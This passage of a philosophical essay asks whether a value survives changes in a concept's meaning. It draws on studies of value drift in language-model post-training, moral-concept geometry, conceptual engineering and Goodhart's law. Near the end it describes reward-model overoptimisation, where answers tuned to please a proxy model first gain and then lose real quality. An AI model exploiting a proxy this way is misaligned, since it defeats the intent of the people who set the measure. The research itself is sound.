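In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used such similarities to translate between embedding models, which turn passages of text into vectors so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. They took a million vectors from each of two models, using different passages for each, and trained a network to translate between them without any matched pairs. They trained it to produce translations that were hard to distinguish from the other model's real vectors, to preserve the relations among the original vectors, and to return a vector to roughly where it started when translating it there and back.

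Jha and colleagues then tested the network on new passages. For each passage, they checked whether the translated vector was closer to the other model's vector for that passage than to its vectors for the other passages in a batch of 8,192. Some pairs of models were so alike that their vectors matched without translation. For the other pairs, untranslated vectors almost never matched, but translated ones matched 82 to 100 per cent of the time.

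Laakso and Cottrell needed colour samples to work out which points in two networks corresponded, whereas here the relations among the vectors were enough to match them. De Blanc's corridor had a mirror image that fitted equally well, but ordinary English text seems too irregular to have that kind of symmetry.

The method worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of text. On hospital records, one translator's accuracy fell from 84 per cent to 1 per cent. Even a perfect translation would show only that two models have the same structure. Such a translation would work just as well between two models trained on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's imaginary language, so it can't establish what either model's representations are about.

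### What models say about immigration

*LLMs grasp morality in concept* (Pock, Ye and Moore, 2023) argues that a language model already grasps morality "in concept" before anyone trains it to have particular values. If so, post-training might change the model's attitudes, its moral concepts or only the way it talks. Researchers can look for changes in the values it expresses, in the geometry of its vectors for moral concepts, or in the inferences it draws with those concepts.

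*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured the values expressed by four Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. At intervals during post-training, the researchers asked each model 550 questions, such as whether to stop immigration, across 11 topics. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

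Expressed values changed most while the models were learning to imitate sample answers. When the smallest Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, the probability of a neutral answer hardly rose, but that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Both shifts were towards the most common stance in the training data, as about 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat samples were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

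Developers usually go on to train a model on pairs of answers, with one marked as better. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that this training changes values very little when it uses standard collections of pairs, because the two answers differ mostly in style. But with one training method, SIMPO, the probability of a supportive answer about climate change rose by 0.27, more than the 0.15 they treat as a change of values in the case of Alpaca.

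They also made 9,453 pairs of opposing answers. When they marked the supportive answers as better, the training method DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53 and SIMPO raised it by 0.15. PPO had no effect, probably because it penalises departures from the earlier model.

We can't tell from changes in a model's answers whether its beliefs, attitudes or concepts have changed, just as we couldn't tell from the woman's eating butter why she had stopped avoiding it. The chatbot in the WildChat conversations tended to avoid taking sides, so the model may simply have learned that way of talking and kept its concepts as they were.

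### Angles between moral concepts

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied the internal geometry of 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, half of them before post-training and half after. They used Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that distinguishes concerns with care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concern, they averaged a model's internal states over scenarios that involved it and subtracted the average over other scenarios, which gave a direction in the model's internal space. If the fairness direction captures fairness, Reddit posts that people labelled as about fairness should lie further along it than other posts.

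Yu and colleagues found that these directions distinguish moral concerns in a way that agrees with human judgements. The arrangement forms before post-training, which then changes parts of it.

They also added a direction to a model's internal state while it was answering, and its moral answers shifted in the expected way. The directions therefore help produce the answers, and effects on decisions are part of a conceptual role. But the experiment doesn't show which inferences connect one moral concept to another, or whether those inferences survive post-training.

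*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined the earlier stage of training. It measured the angles among six directions, one for each of the five concerns and one for liberty, in small models from the OLMo family. The developers of one of these models, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, had published 37 copies saved during the first 36,000 steps of training. The moral directions were about 75 degrees apart on average, while those for a matched set of non-moral concepts were almost exactly at right angles. So the model represents moral concerns as related but distinct. This pattern appeared early, while the accuracy of identifying the concerns from the model's internal states was still rising.

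That suggests the geometry of moral concepts can be stable. But each direction came from only 32 pairs of sentences, and none of the models had gone through post-training. Accuracy also kept rising after the pattern had formed, so how a model handles moral concepts can change even if the overall geometry doesn't.

The study also has a counterpart to Fodor and Lepore's brown cow. Reblitz-Richardson collected 300 dilemmas, 20 for each pair of concerns. In one dilemma between care and authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. If the model's directions for dilemmas depended only on its directions for the two concerns, the direction for dilemmas like this would lie in the plane containing the care and authority directions. On average, the dilemma directions lay in the expected plane 2.7 times as much as in planes for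 mismatched concerns, but they lay mostly outside it. So training might change how a model decides between care and authority without changing its direction for either.

### Questioning the earlier copy

None of the studies cited here measures whether a value concept's inferential role changes during training. Field's definition of a role and Chalmers's test suggest how to measure this, and both are easier to apply to a language model than to a person. Developers can keep a copy of a model from before post-training and put new questions to it at any time, whereas nobody can now question the woman as she was at twenty about health.

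Suppose researchers give a model the premise that a landlord charges two tenants different rents for identical flats, and measure the probability it assigns to various conclusions. They then train the model further and repeat the measurement. The table gives invented results for three kinds of change.

| Probability that the model | Before | After learning a fact | After a change of concept | After a change of attitude |
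| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| calls the rents unfair | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| calls them unfair if the tenant with the lower rent does the repairs | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| calls them unfair if neither tenant does repairs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| recommends equal rents if they are unfair | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If the model has learned that the tenant with the lower rent does the repairs, its new answer of 0.3 matches the answer its earlier copy gave when supposing the same thing, so by Chalmers's test its concept of unfairness is the same. If it no longer calls the rents unfair even when neither tenant does repairs, it departs from what the earlier copy would have said, and its concept has probably changed. If it still judges the rents unfair but no longer recommends equal ones, this looks more like a change of attitude, though a theorist who counts every effect on decisions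 as part of a concept's role would call it a change of concept too.

A real experiment would need hundreds of such inferences, including some from *unfair* to other concepts, such as having a right to complain. It should also include ordinary concepts such as *tall* and *mammal*, because post-training changes how a model answers all kinds of questions. If the inferences for *unfair* changed no more than those for *mammal*, there would be little reason to think the value concept in particular had changed.

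Researchers could also add the fairness direction to a model's internal state before and after post-training, and check whether it makes the same conclusions more probable both times. Either result is possible whether or not the angles between the moral directions have changed.

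## How much change of meaning can a value survive?

An experiment of that kind might show, for example, that a model still draws 96 per cent of its old inferences about what is unfair. If sameness of meaning comes in degrees, somebody must still decide whether that is enough to say the model has the same value.

A similar question arises in conceptual engineering, the project of assessing and trying to improve people's concepts. A new concept counts as an improvement of an old one only if the two are close enough, so conceptual engineers need a standard of closeness.

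### Staying on the subject

Rudolf Carnap wanted to replace vague everyday concepts with exact ones that would be more useful in science. P. F. Strawson complained in 1963 that this only changes the subject. He compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says with a sigh that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Herman Cappelen argues in *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett 2020) that people can stay on the same topic while the meanings of their words change. Suppose two people say "Jill is smart", but one sets a slightly higher standard. Their sentences differ in meaning, but we can correctly report that both said Jill is smart. Similarly, people a century ago and people today can both be talking about families, although the word now covers more households.

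This standard may be too easy to meet when the word states a value. The 1984 United Nations convention defines torture as the deliberate infliction of severe physical or mental pain or suffering for purposes such as getting information. In 2002, lawyers at the US Justice Department advised that physical pain counted only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury, such as organ failure. An official who said "we don't torture" before and after accepting that advice would have been talking about torture both times, but would have ruled out much less the second time.

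Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, argues that Cappelen's answer works against the everyday version of Strawson's complaint but not against a more theoretical one. *Verbal disputes and topic continuity* adds that accounts like Cappelen's make it easier to overlook disputes that are only about words. The official's case suggests that a single person may likewise fail to notice that he has given something up.

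### What a concept is for

In Burgess and colleagues' collection, Sally Haslanger considers instead a concept's function in a community. She suggests that the concept of a family helps people organise domestic life, including who raises children and who inherits. On her view, this function is essential to the concept, rather than the list of households that count as families. In the United States, that list once consisted mainly of households with a husband, a wife and her biological children, and it now includes those with adoptive parents, single parents or same-sex couples. Haslanger doesn't claim that every concept works this way.

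In the same book, Amie Thomasson makes a similar case for marriage. If the concept's function is to mark out close relationships that deserve legal protection, it does this better when it includes same-sex couples, so including them improves the concept without changing the subject.

Cappelen doubts that concepts have functions, except trivial ones such as letting people use "salmon" to talk about salmon. He points out that people use the same word for many different purposes. Thomasson replies that a dog's mouth has a function even though dogs do many things with their mouths. Biologists can look for an organ's function in what it did for the animal's ancestors or in what it now contributes to the body. She thinks we can investigate the functions of words in both ways.

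Her reply is convincing, but sameness of function is a doubtful standard for values. Thomasson points out that a concept may serve only the people in power, who keep it in use. A concept can also keep its function while losing what someone valued. Haslanger imagines a man, Albert, for whom a family is a married man and woman, blessed by a priest, living with their biological children. Suppose he values family above everything, and over thirty years his concept widens to include the two women next door and their adopted son. The concept still organises domestic life, so by the functional standard Albert has kept his value, even though at the start he would have called the change a betrayal of it.

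*Why Conceptual Engineers Should Not Worry About Topics* argues that neither Cappelen's standard nor the functional one determines how far people may revise a concept, and recommends dropping the question. McPherson and Plunkett (2021) keep the question in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*. They distinguish several kinds of continuity, such as whether people can still communicate smoothly, whether they can still talk about what mattered to them, and whether they draw the same inferences. The interests of the people in a conversation determine how much each kind counts and how much continuity is enough.

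Their example is Peter Railton's proposal to redefine what is good for a person as what she would want herself to want if she were fully informed and rational. If the new definition caused no misunderstandings but "good" stopped guiding people's decisions, people deliberating about how to live would say that Railton had changed the topic. People who mainly wanted to understand one another might not say this.

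This is sensible for a conversation, where the participants can agree on what they need. But the woman who resolved at twenty to look after her health can't consult herself at fifty. If her younger and older selves have different interests, they may set different thresholds, and we still have to choose between them.

### Asking the person who held the value first

One could let the earlier person judge whether the value has survived. The test is whether the woman at twenty, if she knew what she learns by fifty, would accept her later concept of health as a fair account of what she cared about. This resembles Chalmers's test, but concerns what she would have approved rather than what she would have believed. It gives a plausible result for torture, since the people who drafted the convention would surely have rejected the Justice Department's reading.

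It is hard to decide how much to tell her. A list of medical findings might mean little to her at twenty. But if we also gave her thirty years to absorb them, she would become the woman of fifty, who naturally approves of her own concept. The earlier person may also be prejudiced, as many people will think Albert is. In that case, a refusal shows only that the value has changed, not that it has changed for the worse.

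In practice, whoever holds a value at the time decides whether to accept the next change in it, and she compares the change with the concept she has now.

### Nine small turns

Suppose a concept's meaning is a direction in a space, with similarity measured by cosines as in the word models, and the concept turns by 10 degrees a year relative to the others. Grindrod and colleagues would count this as differential instability. Each year's concept has a similarity of about 0.98 to the previous year's, but its similarity to the original depends on which way it turns each year.

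| Number of turns | Similarity to the original, turning the same way each time | Similarity to the original, turning in unrelated directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.87 |

Nine 10-degree turns in the same direction add up to 90 degrees, which reduces the cosine similarity to the original to zero. If the turns are in unrelated directions, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, then each multiplies the similarity by cos 10°, or about 0.985, and after nine turns it is about 0.87. It would take about 45 such turns to bring the similarity down to 0.5, compared with six in a single direction.

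So a value can survive many small random changes, but not steady pressure in one direction. Convenience is one such pressure, and the preference for simple values that Ngo describes is another. Good evidence can have the same effect. If thinness really matters less to health than the woman thought, study after study will turn her concept the same way. We can't tell from how far it has turned whether she has been learning or deceiving herself.

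*Schelling fences on slippery slopes* describes what happens when each change also affects the person who decides on the next one. Someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he will still be a pacifist and can give the money to charity. He would take five pills and no more. But after five, the Gandhi deciding on the sixth is only 95 per cent as reluctant as the original, and he is content to go down to 90 per cent. If each Gandhi accepts a further 5 per cent reduction, the last one is a murderer, which the first would never have agreed to become.

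The suggested remedy is to choose a stopping point in advance and set a penalty for passing it. Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth pill.

Gandhi's pills weaken his opposition to murder. Suppose that each pill instead removed 1 per cent of killings from what he counts as murder. After each pill, he could still say that he opposed murder as firmly as ever, but an oath never to commit murder would rule out fewer and fewer killings. An oath to take only five pills would still work, because the pills don't affect his concept of five. The woman could protect her value in a similar way by resolving to walk two miles a day instead of resolving to stay healthy. But a rule strict enough to stop harmful drift can also stop her from acting on what she learns, for example that walking is bad for her knees.

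### The best of a thousand options

Even a new concept very close to the old one can be dangerous if an agent searches hard for whatever satisfies it best. Suppose the two concepts give the same scores to 990 of 1,000 options and different scores to the other ten. An agent choosing at random would pick one of the ten only 1 per cent of the time, but an agent choosing the option with the highest new score may do so far more often, because any option whose new score is much too high will rank at or near the top.

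How often this happens depends on the size of the errors. Suppose the old scores follow a bell curve, and the new concept's errors about the ten options follow a bell curve centred on zero. If the errors vary as much as the scores do, the new concept's top option is one of the ten a little more than 10 per cent of the time. If the errors vary five times as much, it is one of the ten about 95 per cent of the time. In that second case, the agent's choice is usually not much better than an average option by the old concept.

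This is a case of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it for control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish several ways this happens. One is the selection of errors just described. In another, the most extreme options lie outside the range in which two measures used to agree. Garrabrant's example is that tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, needed leg braces to walk. At twenty, the woman may have noticed that the thinner people she knew were healthier, but that pattern doesn't hold for people so thin that they are starving.

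Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in language models in 2022. They used a large model's scores in place of human judgements and trained smaller models to imitate them. When they then optimised answers to please a small model, the large model's scores rose at first and later fell. For the method of producing many answers and keeping the one the small model liked best, they fitted the formula

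R = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain in the large model's score and α and β are positive constants. The distance d measures how far the selection has moved the answers from the ones the model would ordinarily give. (It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence.) According to the formula, the gain is greatest when d = α/2β, and at twice that distance it has disappeared.

An agent can reduce the danger by optimising less. Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 that an agent could choose at random from, say, the best tenth of its options. In the example, the best tenth contains 100 options, at most ten of them doubtful, so the agent picks a doubtful one at most 10 per cent of the time, however large the errors are. If it chose from the best hundredth instead, all ten options might be doubtful. The drawback of choosing at random is that the agent usually misses the best option.

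An agent that still has its old concept can score every option by both the old concept and the new one, then check the ten on which they disagree. If it avoids those ten, it loses nothing by the old standard unless one of them was the best option. Developers can use a saved copy of the earlier model to make this comparison, and the woman can try to remember what she used to count as healthy. After nine small turns, though, there may be no reliable record of the original concept.

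Most people don't optimise very hard. The woman chooses among the breakfasts in her kitchen, and on most mornings the same one would probably be healthiest under both her old and new concepts. Her value may therefore survive a change in the meaning of "health" that would be disastrous in an agent able to rearrange her whole life to get the highest score.

### When a change is a correction

Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic. They feared that anaesthetics would harm the babies, and many believed that newborns hardly felt pain. In 1987, K. J. S. Anand and colleagues reported a trial in which some premature babies received the painkiller fentanyl during surgery as well as the usual light anaesthetic. These babies had smaller stress responses and fewer complications than the others, and practice changed.

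The surgeons had always thought they should spare their patients pain, and they learned that this value also applied to patients they had left out. Haslanger calls this kind of improvement "epistemic", because people get a better grasp of what a concept already covers. She calls an improvement "semantic" when it changes what the concept covers. Chalmers's test supports calling the surgeons' change epistemic. If a surgeon in 1950 had supposed that newborns feel pain as older children do, he would presumably have agreed that they needed an anaesthetic.

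Crabs are a harder case. A 2022 British law on animal sentience included crabs, lobsters and octopuses, after scientists reviewed the evidence that they can suffer. A crab may protect an injured claw and leave a good shelter to avoid electric shocks, which is part of what people associate with pain. If crabs also feel something unpleasant, the law corrected an oversight. If it isn't clear what feeling would amount to in a crab, the old concept may have been indefinite, like the chemist's concept of carbon before anyone knew of carbon-14, and the law made it more definite.

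Some changes that look like corrections don't depend on new facts. The seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale wrote that a husband couldn't be guilty of raping his wife, because she had consented by marrying him. English courts gave up this rule only in 1991. Haslanger says that people who didn't count forced sex in marriage as rape were wrong about rape, and she wants to be able to say that they had the same concept of it that we have.

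Hale knew what forced sex was, so Chalmers's test suggests that he either reasoned badly or had a different concept. His own explanation is some evidence that he reasoned badly, because he appealed to consent, and a wedding vow is a poor reason to think that a woman consents when she later refuses. If consent was what mattered to him, later courts corrected his mistake. But if the law of his time mainly protected the claims of husbands and fathers, the exception suited that purpose, and later courts replaced the value behind it with a better one.

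Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, asks what makes one concept better than another, and who has the authority to say so. The person whose value has changed is a poor judge, since she will usually think the change was for the better. After fifty pills, Gandhi might say he used to be squeamish, and the Justice Department's lawyers could say they had only made a vague word precise. Extending a value to more beings is not enough to show that it has improved either. People who think embryos are persons say that others have overlooked someone, and their opponents deny it.

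A more informative test is whether the reasons people originally had for the value support the change. The surgeons used anaesthetics because patients feel pain, which turned out to be just as good a reason to use them on newborns. The convention's drafters wanted to protect prisoners from cruelty, which is no reason to allow any pain milder than that of organ failure. This test is easiest to apply to what the psychologists Joshua Knobe and Sandeep Prasada call dual character concepts, which Haslanger discusses. People will say that a dogmatic laboratory worker is a scientist in one sense but not in another. They have both a list of a scientist's visible features and an idea of the values behind it, so they can use the values to correct the list.

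Whether the woman corrected her concept of health therefore depends on why she wanted to be thin. If she expected thinness to keep her active into old age, she has the same reason to care more about strength once she learns that it does this better. If she mainly wanted people to admire her figure, and called that health because it sounded more respectable, then at fifty she has a different value, though probably a better one.
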